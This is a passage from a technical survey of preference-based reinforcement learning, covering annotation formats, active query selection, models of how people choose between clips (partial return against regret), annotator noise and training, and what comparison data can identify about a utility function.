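−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest when d = 0. A tie therefore pulls the two utilities together, much as a long run of evenly split answers would. Many programs discard ties instead and lose this evidence.

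The half-answer rule is right for items that are equally good, but some methods also apply it to items that the annotator can't rank. The doctor who declines to rank two treatments may still decline after a slight improvement to the first one, while clearly preferring the improved version to the original. Half-answers would pull all three utilities to the same value, which contradicts that preference. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" avoid the problem.

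### Rankings, and labels from models

A ranking of five items implies ten pairwise comparisons, but Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can provide the extra information reliably. Katkuri and colleagues tested rankings against pairs using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and doesn't get tired.

Their annotator, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which images of a simulated robot arm showed more progress on a task. In each of 182 rounds, it answered four questions, either about pairs or about groups of three, four or five images. One pairwise method had the model choose immediately, while the other had it write an analysis first, which doubled the number of calls. The table shows the trained agents' average success rate over five runs, with rankings fitted by the full Plackett–Luce likelihood.

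| Training signal | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, immediate choice | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, analysis first | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Simulator's true reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings did at least as well as pairs at closing the door but worse at opening the drawer. Some of the standard errors are about 20 points, so many of these gaps could be due to chance. The best size of ranking also varied between tasks, and an engineer wouldn't know it in advance. Averaged over the three sizes, rankings led to success rates of 80%, 47% and 30%, against 89%, 39% and 38% for pairs with an immediate choice. Rankings therefore showed no clear gain, even though each one implied three to ten comparisons.

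Splitting the rankings into pairs made little difference either. The largest gap was on the button task with five images, where success was 26% with the full likelihood and 7% with splitting, but this gap was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rankings did allow a smaller version of the experiment, with one ranking of three images per round, in which the model answered 182 questions instead of 728. Success at opening the drawer then averaged 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%.

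The last row of the table suggests that the quality of the labels, or of the utility functions fitted to them, mattered more than their format. On the door-closing task, even the best preference-trained agents succeeded only about half as often as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers had also made labeling fairly easy for the model by picking tasks whose completion is clearly visible, placing the camera to suit each one and making the robot transparent so it wouldn't block the view. Even so, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced no successful policies in preliminary tests on another task.

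### Strength of preference

Large projects usually ask about each pair only once, so they can't judge the strength of a preference from repeated answers. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) looked for other evidence of strength, such as response time. People tend to decide faster when the difference is large, but some annotators are faster than others, so a raw time means little on its own.

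ResponseRank avoids this problem by sorting each annotator's answers separately by response time. Suppose an annotator picks A over C in 1.2 seconds and A over B in 2.3 seconds. The method ranks A's lead over C first, then A's lead over B, then zero. It fits this ranking with the Plackett–Luce model, using the leads as the items. Including zero pushes both leads to be positive, as the annotator's choices require. Only the order of the times matters, so an answer delayed by a phone call does limited damage. With only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

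In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. When the researchers combined all the annotators' response times into one list, most of this advantage disappeared.

Response times, however, did not help with real annotators. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies from language models, with four answers for each pair. They tested the fitted utility functions on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well such functions pick out better replies. Response times may have failed because they included the time crowdworkers spent explaining and categorising their choices. Asking people directly whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators raised it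 by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer pairs.

However, measuring that agreement takes four answers per pair, so a team that would otherwise ask one person about each pair may not save any answers by using fewer pairs. The researchers also tried the method on four simulated control tasks with 5,000 comparisons each, using the true difference in score as the measure of strength. The agents generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

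### Measuring what a question is worth

Once the format is settled, the program has to pick the next pair. Suppose the engineer knows that each minute lowers utility by one unit, but thinks a near-miss is equally likely to lower it by 0.5 units or 4. If a near-miss lowers utility by 0.5, route A leads B by 2.5 and the supervisor should choose A 92% of the time. If it lowers utility by 4, A trails by 1 and the supervisor should choose A 27% of the time. The supervisor's answer will therefore help distinguish the two weightings.

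The usual measure of this help is the expected information. Let *p* be the predicted chance of choosing the first item, and let

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

be the uncertainty of the answer in bits. H is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certain answer. The expected information is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions:

information = H(average of p) − average of H(p).

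For A against B, the average prediction is 60%, which has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. The separate predictions have uncertainties of 0.39 and 0.84 bits, which average 0.61. The supervisor's answer therefore provides about 0.36 bits of information on average. If the supervisor picks A, the probability of the 0.5-minute weighting rises from 50% to 77%. If the supervisor picks B, the probability of the 4-minute weighting rises to 91%.

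The table compares this question with three others. Route D takes 11 minutes and has no near-misses. Route E is a new route that takes as long as C and has the same number of near-misses.

| Question | Chance of first route if a near-miss costs 0.5 | Chance if it costs 4 | Uncertainty of the answer | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 92% | 27% | 0.97 bits | 0.36 bits |
| A or D | 50% | 0.1% | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
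| B or C | 73% | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0 |
| C or E | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

B and C have the same number of near-misses, so both weightings predict the same answer and the question provides no information. A simpler rule, which picks the pair with the most uncertain answer, would choose C and E, but that answer is uncertain only because the supervisor would choose at random. Selecting by uncertainty alone therefore tends to waste questions on comparisons between nearly identical options.

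Selection by disagreement avoids this mistake. The program fits several utility functions, called an ensemble, and picks the pair on which their predictions differ most. With the two weightings as the ensemble, the predictions differ by about 65 percentage points for A or B and not at all for the last two questions. Ensembles are often used with neural networks because they require less computation than a full probability distribution over the weights.

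### Information that changes the decision

None of these measures depends on what the agent will do with the answer. If all the routes are open, D is the best choice under the 4-minute weighting and ties with A under the other, so the agent can take D without asking anything, and the 0.36 bits from comparing A and B are worthless. If D is closed, the best route is A under one weighting and B under the other, so the same question becomes valuable.

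In *APRIL*, Akrour and colleagues used this idea to choose what to show the expert next. The expert compares each new demonstration with the best one so far. To score a candidate, the algorithm takes the higher of the candidate's utility and the current best's utility under each plausible weighting, then averages the results. Suppose A is the current best, with a utility of −11 if near-misses are penalized lightly and −18 if they are penalized heavily. B's utilities are −13.5 and −17. The higher values are −11 and −17, so B scores −14. C scores −14.5, no better than stopping at A, and D scores −11. The algorithm would therefore show D next, although comparing A with B would provide more bits of information.

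With many weights, the exact average takes too much computation, so the algorithm approximates it by fitting the utility function twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new demonstration and once as if the expert had preferred the old one. On the car and cancer treatment problems, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons, without needing an expert's demonstration. The experts were simulated, and the researchers didn't try random selection on these two problems. They did try it on an artificial problem, picking the best of 1,000 random points, where their rule had a clear advantage with 10 weights but random selection caught up as the number of weights rose towards 100.

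### Active querying with neural networks

Active selection has had mixed results in deep PBRL, where the utility function is a neural network with far more than 100 weights. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, found much the same with only 10 questions per task. Their agents learned from fixed sets of recordings of a simulated robot arm. The researchers changed only how the method picked questions. Across seven tasks, agents had an average score of 58 with random questions and 57 with questions chosen by disagreement. Random selection was better on four of the seven.

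The OPRIDE paper argues that ensembles of utility functions often disagree about situations that don't matter. In the warehouse, for example, they might disagree about a corner that no good route passes through. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function for each utility function, which estimates the total utility to expect from a state onward. It then asks about the pair of trajectories whose difference in value the ensemble disagrees about most. The routes give a rough illustration if we use their total utilities in place of values. Depending on the utility function, A's lead over B is 2.5 or −1, a gap of 3.5, while its lead over D is 0 or −7, a gap of 7, so the rule would ask about A and D.

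With this rule, the average on the seven tasks rose to 83. Most of the improvement came from two tasks, inserting a peg (from 14 with random questions to 79) and sweeping (from 29 to 79). The rule added less than a point on a button-pressing task. In a wider test on ten tasks, OPRIDE averaged 65 and the best competing method averaged 57. However, a few of those tasks are poor tests of how well the questions were chosen. An agent trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5 at pushing an object, almost the same as OPRIDE's 59.1. At soccer, an agent trained on the reverse of the true reward scored 44.0, and OPRIDE scored 45.4.

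*PB²* suggests that disagreement is also weak because the members of a neural ensemble soon become too similar to represent the program's uncertainty. The researchers gave each of several agents its own utility function from an ensemble, and the agents still ended up on overlapping paths. On walking tasks, this method did about as well as QPA, a leading method that keeps no estimate of uncertainty and picks random pairs from the agent's recent behaviour. It often did somewhat better than QPA in small navigation tests, so the ensemble was of some use.

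Their remedy is to make the behaviour itself more varied. Three agents share one utility function. One maximises it, and the other two also earn a bonus for visiting states that set them apart, as long as their scores stay within 10% of the first agent's. The annotator then compares clips from different agents. On a navigation task, the method scored −211 on average with four answers from the annotator, compared with −406 for QPA. With ten answers, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. Results varied widely between runs.

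Varied behaviour helped most when the annotators were unreliable. In one test, simulated annotators answered at random whenever two clips' scores were within 10% of each other. A walking robot trained by PB² reached a score of about 750, compared with 400 for QPA. With error-free annotators, the two methods performed comparably. A question's value therefore depends partly on whether the annotator can answer it, and pairs that the program selects as informative may be too similar for a person to tell apart.

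*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also has the agent seek out useful behaviour. While there are questions left to ask, the agent plans actions that it predicts will have high utility or that lead to situations where its predictions are uncertain, including its predictions of how the environment will respond. To choose questions, the program searches all the recorded behaviour for pairs that combine high predicted utility with high uncertainty.

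On ten robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 76%, compared with 61% to 63% for three other methods. Without its rule for picking pairs, UBP2 averaged 69% and did worse on every task. The largest drop was in sweeping an object into a hole, from 36% to 11%. Learning faster raises these averages, so they don't show how much better the final agents were. Picking pairs purely by uncertainty led to an average success rate of 0.1% on the door-opening task, compared with 71% for the full method in the main tests. The annotators here were also simulated, using the true reward.

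### Choosing a whole batch in advance

All of these methods need one answer, or a small group of answers, before choosing the next question. Teams that train language models often send thousands of comparisons to annotators at once, so they have to choose them before seeing any answers. Han and colleagues studied this case for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate utility function. Because labelling replies costs much more than generating them, they suggest generating many replies per prompt and labelling only the most useful pairs.

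They prove that, with enough answers, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most a constant times

tr(I Σ⁺) / n.

Here *n* is the number of answers, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix Σ records how much the chosen pairs vary along each direction of the model's weights, and Σ⁺ is its generalised inverse. The matrix *I* measures how strongly the model's behaviour depends on each direction. A good batch therefore varies a lot in the directions that affect behaviour most. If every question in the warehouse were B or C, Σ would contain no variation in near-misses, and no number of answers would determine how heavily to penalise them. Han and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so no other way of fitting the answers can do fundamentally better with the same batch.

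Both matrices depend on the best model, which nobody knows yet. The method uses the starting model instead, which is provably nearly as good if training doesn't change the model too much. The proofs also assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations with 200 prompts and 16 replies to each, their method reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with Dope, an earlier method for designing batches, and by 58% to 61% compared with a version of ActiveDPO adapted to choose everything in one batch. Picking replies that the starting model was likely to produce worked badly. Picking pairs at random worked better but needed more answers than the designed batch, especially when the budget was small.

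The researchers then trained real language models. On film reviews, labelling 175 selected pairs out of 1,000 led to better results than labelling the first 175. On a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, they kept 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs, so the method served mainly to exclude pairs. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, favoured the resulting models over ones trained on arbitrary pairs.

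## What the method assumes about how a person chooses

The guarantees for choosing a batch in advance hold only if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. When each step has its own utility, this model assumes that an annotator's utility function stays the same from one answer to the next. It also assumes that the annotator judges a clip by the total utility of its steps, regardless of what might happen afterwards, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals.

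### Stable utilities

Fitting one utility function to a thousand answers assumes that the first and the last reflect the same preferences. But answers also depend on what annotators have already seen. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car saved time, for example by overtaking, and the other was more cautious. One group had first watched a video of the car driving well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen no video.

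People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, and only the answers given with extreme confidence. The study shows that answers can shift, but it doesn't measure how much they shift in ordinary labelling.

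The crash video probably changed what people expected of this car, not how much they dislike crashes. A program that treats every answer as a statement of utility can't separate the two, so it would assign a lower utility for saving time to the people who saw the crashes.

Other influences are harder to measure. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Dandekar and colleagues cite psychological research in which the order and framing of options affected people's choices. They shuffled their own questions, which keeps order effects from favouring one kind of clip but doesn't measure them.

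### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

Suppose the warehouse robot is eight minutes from its destination and each minute lowers utility by 1. It drives for two minutes in each of two clips, towards the destination in clip A and away from it in clip B. Both clips have a partial return (the sum of their per-step utilities) of −2, so the standard model predicts that annotators will split evenly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give a similar example on a grid and suspect that most readers will prefer the clip in which the agent gets closer to its goal.

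They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available ones:

regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)].

V\*(s) is the total utility to expect from state *s* if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. Q\*(s, a) is the total if it takes action *a* first and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each term is therefore the utility that one action throws away. The choice probability has the same S-shaped form as before:

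P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A)))).

When chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end)).

Clip A ends six minutes from the destination, so its regret is −8 − (−2 − 6) = 0. Clip B ends ten minutes away, so its regret is −8 − (−2 − 10) = 4. Under the regret model, the annotator has a 98% chance of choosing A.

Subtracting the value of the starting state adjusts for a difficult start, but partial return does not make this adjustment. A robot that drives perfectly has zero regret wherever it starts.

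The models also treat luck differently. Suppose the robot turns into an aisle that is usually blocked and happens to find it clear. Partial return scores the quick trip well, while regret counts the turn as a mistake, just as buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. A variant called change in expected return uses the second regret formula, with the sign reversed, even when chance plays a part, so it credits the robot for where it actually ended up. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, uses another variant, which adds the value of the final state to the partial return but does not subtract the value of the starting state.

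All these models agree when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, because then nothing is left to anticipate. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this choice also matters for language models that reason in steps, because people judge an unfinished attempt by where it seems to be heading.

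### Which model fits people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on a delivery game. A van moves around a 10-by-10 grid, paying $1 or $2 per move depending on the road surface. It earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the game. Paid online workers each learned these amounts, drove the van and compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

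On answers held back from fitting, the average logistic loss was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The partial-return model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The clearer evidence is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

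The researchers then trained agents on the answers. With about 180 or more preferences, both the regret model and the partial return model always led to near-optimal driving. With sets of roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often, although for the smallest sets the difference in average scores could be due to chance. The researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve the partial return model's performance, and without that data the model did worse than random driving.

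*Residual Reward Models* (2025) provides a smaller piece of evidence. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true return displayed above it. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is evidence against the assumption that people choose by partial return under the official reward, but it doesn't clearly support regret, since the volunteers may have cared about something the reward left out.

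Many PBRL experiments use simulated annotators who compare true partial returns, which favours methods that make the same assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this by having its simulated annotators compare whole trajectories by change in expected return. The drawback is that the program must then divide each judgement among more steps.

### When a learned advantage serves as a reward

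*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why programs built on partial return work so well if people answer by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the difference between the sums through the same curve. If the answers follow regret, a program that assumes partial return therefore learns the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and uses it as the reward. This advantage is the negative of a single step's regret.

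In the warehouse, a minute driving towards the destination has an advantage of 0, a minute waiting has −1 and a minute driving away has −2. An agent that collects these numbers as rewards gets its highest possible total, 0, by never making a mistake, so its best policy is the same as under the true utilities. Each mistake also lowers its score at once, which speeds up learning. In the researchers' tests on small grids, agents learned faster from the fitted advantages than from the true reward.

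Comparisons of equally long segments don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Suppose the fitted rewards are all 1.5 too high, so that driving towards the destination scores 1.5 a minute and driving away scores −0.5. The robot then gains 1 point every time it goes forward a minute and back a minute, and if it doesn't discount later rewards, it will shuttle back and forth forever instead of delivering anything. Rewards that are too low can make an agent end a task it should continue.

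Knox and colleagues compared treating the advantage as a reward with taking the highest-scoring action in each state, a choice that stays the same if every score is off by the same amount. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated preferences. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better, based on whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop. Mistaking an advantage for a reward therefore does little harm as long as the best action in every state scores close to 0. Letting segments continue past the end of the task, with a score of 0 for every later step, pushes the best actions' scores toward 0 but doesn't guarantee that they get close.

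Like long-run values, advantages become wrong if the environment changes. When the environment stays the same, an engineer can train a policy without first learning a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) does this with contrastive preference learning, which assumes people compare behaviors by regret and fits the policy directly to their comparisons.

The same reasoning makes sense of the common practice of training chatbots to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, without considering later turns. This is short-sighted if the scores are rewards but correct if they are advantages, because an advantage already includes the later consequences.

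### Expectations about the agent

The regret model assumes that annotators imagine a perfect agent continuing from the end of each clip, but those who had watched the simulated car crash presumably imagined a worse one. Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under whatever policy the annotator expects the agent to follow. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if an annotator prefers it, an imperfect driver trained on that preference may go over the edge.

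The researchers used simulated annotators to test how expectations about an agent affect its score on a small grid with cliffs, where the agent made a certain share of its moves at random. Accurate expectations usually led to better scores. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.9 if the annotators knew this and between 1.7 and 3.5 if they expected random moves. When half its moves were random, it scored −7.4 if the annotators knew this and −8.5 if they expected perfection. With 10% random moves, however, it scored higher when the annotators expected perfection (3.1) than when their expectations were accurate (1.5). The researchers recommend showing annotators typical recordings of the current agent before they answer.

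### Errors that depend on more than utility

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one item's utility is 1 higher than another's, people choose the worse item 27% of the time, whether the two are easy or hard to compare. The model assumes that only the items' positions on a utility scale matter, which economists call *simple scalability*. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives a counterexample from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. From these rates, the model predicts that they would choose KitKat over fruit snacks 88% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time.

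These figures could arise because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or because people with different tastes each choose with perfect consistency. Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on judgements of how similar images look, and in both cases differences between people explained the answers better. Hard comparisons may still be common, but pooled answers are weak evidence for them. Asking the same person the same question many times would give stronger evidence.

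Misunderstanding and inattention are easier to document. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who used the same delivery game, discarded the answers of 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. These people had scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of around 50 points between the two outcomes makes a preference for hitting the sheep practically impossible.

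### Errors that a filter misses

Methods that clean up preference data usually assume that every answer has the same chance of being reversed, which is called constant noise. RIME, a leading method of this kind, looks for answers that contradict the current utility function, discards some and reverses the most suspicious. An answer for clip B stands out if the function gives clip A a 95% chance of being preferred, but if that chance is only 55%, a wrong answer looks no stranger than a right one.

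Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with simulated annotators whose errors depended on the clips' content. They used three simulated walking and running robots and three robot-arm tasks, with error rates from 10% to 40%. The table gives the average final score on the walking and running tasks when 30% of the answers were wrong. "Near-ties" are pairs to which the current utility function gives almost equal scores.

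| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips, compared directly | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar clips, compared by a neural network's summary | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Clips with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Near-ties | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Near-ties and similar clips, compared directly | 369 | 295 | 156 |
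| Near-ties and similar clips, compared by summary | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Near-ties and different joint forces | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Chosen to get past RIME's filter | 550 | 408 | 85 |

Every kind of patterned error did more harm than random errors on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but most did less harm on Walker. The ranking of individual error types is unreliable because each figure averages only five runs, whose scores often varied by 100 points or more. At an error rate of 10%, patterned errors did more harm than random ones in 83% of the comparisons on these three robots.

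The researchers tested only one noise-filtering method, RIME, because another, TREND, had no public code. They also tested three methods without a filter, and RIME did not come first in 94% of comparisons on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. SURF, which uses its own utility function to label extra pairs, often did worst, probably because it multiplied the annotators' mistakes. RUNE tended to be the most stable.

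The errors on near-ties are harsher than one would expect from a person. Someone who can't tell two clips apart will guess and be right half the time, whereas these annotators got every selected pair wrong. Li and colleagues had no human annotators but tested vision-language models, whose errors fell mostly on similar-looking images. In a pole-balancing task, the smallest model answered 46% of questions wrongly, yet the agent trained on its answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with random errors at the same rate. Mistakes about nearly identical images do little damage because either answer is nearly right. The two larger models made far fewer errors, but their errors did slightly more harm than random ones. On a harder robot soccer task, no agent trained on the models' answers succeeded.

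### Changing the model to fit people

Replacing partial return with regret is the obvious fix, but it makes fitting harder. The program needs the best achievable value of each state under a utility function it is still learning, and these values change whenever the weights do. Knox and colleagues' 2022 method prepares a set of policies in advance and records how much of each feature every policy accumulates from each state. For example, from a junction, one policy might take six more minutes and have one near-miss, while another takes nine minutes and has none. If a near-miss counts as two minutes, their values are −8 and −9, so the program uses −8, the higher value. If it counts as four minutes, the values are −10 and −9, so the program uses −9.

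This is quick, but it underestimates the value of a state if the best policy isn't in the set. It also requires good knowledge of how the environment responds, which is hard to get for a physical robot or a long conversation. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that includes the long-run value of a segment's last state and action, and may need less of this knowledge than regret does. None of these models accounts for inattention, and a belief-based model also requires finding out what each annotator expects.

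### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to get people to answer as the model assumes. In one experiment, they showed each segment's partial return or regret beside it. Calculating these values requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment only tests whether people's preferences can be influenced. In other experiments, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities or changed only the question. They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

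| Method | Target | People in the group | Answers closer to the target model? | Better utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figures | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figures | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
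| New question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Training was more effective than rewording but also more demanding. After learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game, people rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned partial return. The researchers suspect that fatigue explains why the regret training didn't carry over to the new game, which is possible, although 2.4 is still close to "very easy". Another reason may be that people already leaned towards regret. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial-return model fitted the choices of people trained in partial return.

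Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage answers based on change in expected return. The answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

Training annotators may alter the preferences it is supposed to help measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their training changes only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. Training people in partial return amounts to asking them a different question, and their answers can be informative even if they wouldn't have given them unprompted. People trained in partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret, so they could evidently follow a rule without adopting it.

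The reply is less convincing outside the laboratory. The researchers had taught the participants the value of every coin and sheep, so they could check whether the fitted utilities came closer to the truth. An annotator judging a care robot or a chatbot has not been taught such values, and may form an opinion while answering. Training could then shape that opinion, and a better fit to the model wouldn't reveal it. Dandekar and colleagues accept showing annotators recordings of the agent if the recordings are representative, but consider it manipulation to hide the agent's failures in order to steer the answers. There is no equally simple test for lessons in how to judge, but developers could at least ask people who had no training to compare the finished agents.

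## What comparison data can and cannot determine

Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and can answer unlimited comparisons, so an engineer can measure every choice probability as precisely as needed. A quantity is identifiable if these answers would determine it. The ranking of the warehouse routes and the trade-off between minutes and near-misses are both identifiable. Some other properties of the utility function are not, and a few of them affect how the agent behaves.

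### Level, scale and missing links

The model uses only differences in utility, so adding a constant to every route's utility changes neither the answers to comparisons nor which route is best. Adding a constant to every step's utility can change which behavior is best, because attempts can differ in length. The agent may then do best by never finishing, like the robot that shuttled back and forth instead of delivering anything, and comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal the error. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers commonly make every attempt last the same number of steps. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the error only if annotators add up the utilities of the steps, which people may not do.

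Comparisons alone cannot separate the size of the utilities from the annotator's consistency. Let *w* be the true weights and τ the temperature, which is higher for people who choose more randomly. As *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains, the answers depend only on *w*/τ, so doubling both *w* and τ does not affect them. The paper fixes the scale by making the weights add up to 1. Of the two supervisors discussed earlier, the first had fitted penalties of 1 for a minute and 2 for a near-miss, and the second had 0.5 and 1. On this scale, both have weights of ⅓ and ⅔, but the first has a temperature of ⅓ and the second has a temperature of ⅔.

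The scale of the learned utility function is set by convention rather than measured from the comparisons. A careless supervisor who strongly dislikes near-misses can give the same answers as a careful one who dislikes them slightly. The best route is the same in both cases, but the scale matters if the engineer wants to add a cost measured in other units, such as the price of electricity.

Some items may also be harder to judge than others. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each item an average utility and a spread, and proves that comparisons cannot determine the level of the utilities or the joint scale of utilities and spreads. The paper therefore adds information about how individual items compare with two fixed levels of utility. In a simulation, this recovered both the averages and the spreads, while comparisons alone did not.

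Suppose the supervisor compares routes within each of two warehouses but never compares a route in one with a route in the other. Adding 100 to the utility of every route in the second warehouse would not change the predicted answer to any of these comparisons. In general, each group of items linked by a chain of comparisons has its own free constant, which *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses in one of its proofs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, therefore defines identifiability for a particular comparison graph, the network in which items are points and compared pairs are links.

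Shared features can bridge such gaps. If an extra minute lowers utility by the same amount in both warehouses, the penalty learned in one applies in the other. But comparisons can't determine the effect of a feature that is always the same for both options in a pair. If the second warehouse is freezing cold, comparing two of its routes can't show how bad the cold is.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through a small example in which the choice is whether to keep or replace an engine. The comparisons always concern the same engine at the same mileage. The survey recovers utilities from them using the formula behind direct preference optimization.

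| Engine | Action | True utility | Recovered utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | Keep | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage | Replace | −0.5 | −1.26 |
| High mileage | Keep | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| High mileage | Replace | −0.5 | −0.40 |

The recovered numbers give the correct gaps between keeping and replacing, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, but they make running a low-mileage engine slightly worse than running a high-mileage one, when it is actually 0.8 better. This error doesn't matter for a single decision, but an agent that used these numbers to plan ahead would underestimate the benefit of a newer engine. Comparisons of language-model replies to the same prompt have the same structure.

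### Different per-step utilities, same answers

Suppose a robot always starts eight minutes from its destination. One utility function gives it −1 for every minute. Another uses the advantages from the earlier example: 0 for a minute towards the destination, −1 for waiting and −2 for driving away. A direct run scores −8 under the first function and 0 under the second. A run that begins with a minute in the wrong direction takes ten minutes and scores −10 and −2 respectively. The second function always scores a complete run 8 higher than the first, so comparisons between complete runs cannot show which function is right.

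The two functions are related by potential shaping, which turns one per-step utility R₁ into another, R₂:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state that equals zero where the task ends. In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is minus the number of minutes left. Along a run, the Φ of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the value at the start remains. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that potential shaping is nearly the only ambiguity when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare complete runs. Two per-step utilities then predict the same answers if and only if they differ by potential shaping and Φ has the same value at every starting state, except that steps the agent can never reach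 may have any utility.

Comparing short clips can distinguish the two functions, because only the second predicts that annotators will prefer two minutes of travel towards the destination to two minutes away from it. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible segments, including segments of different lengths, determine the utility of every step that can occur. This result assumes that annotators judge segments by partial return. If they judge by regret, the program will learn the second function even if the true utility of each minute is −1.

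For training an agent, much of this doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues also describe every change to the utilities that leaves the set of best policies alone. A new function R₂ has the same best policies as the old one if there is some function Ψ for which

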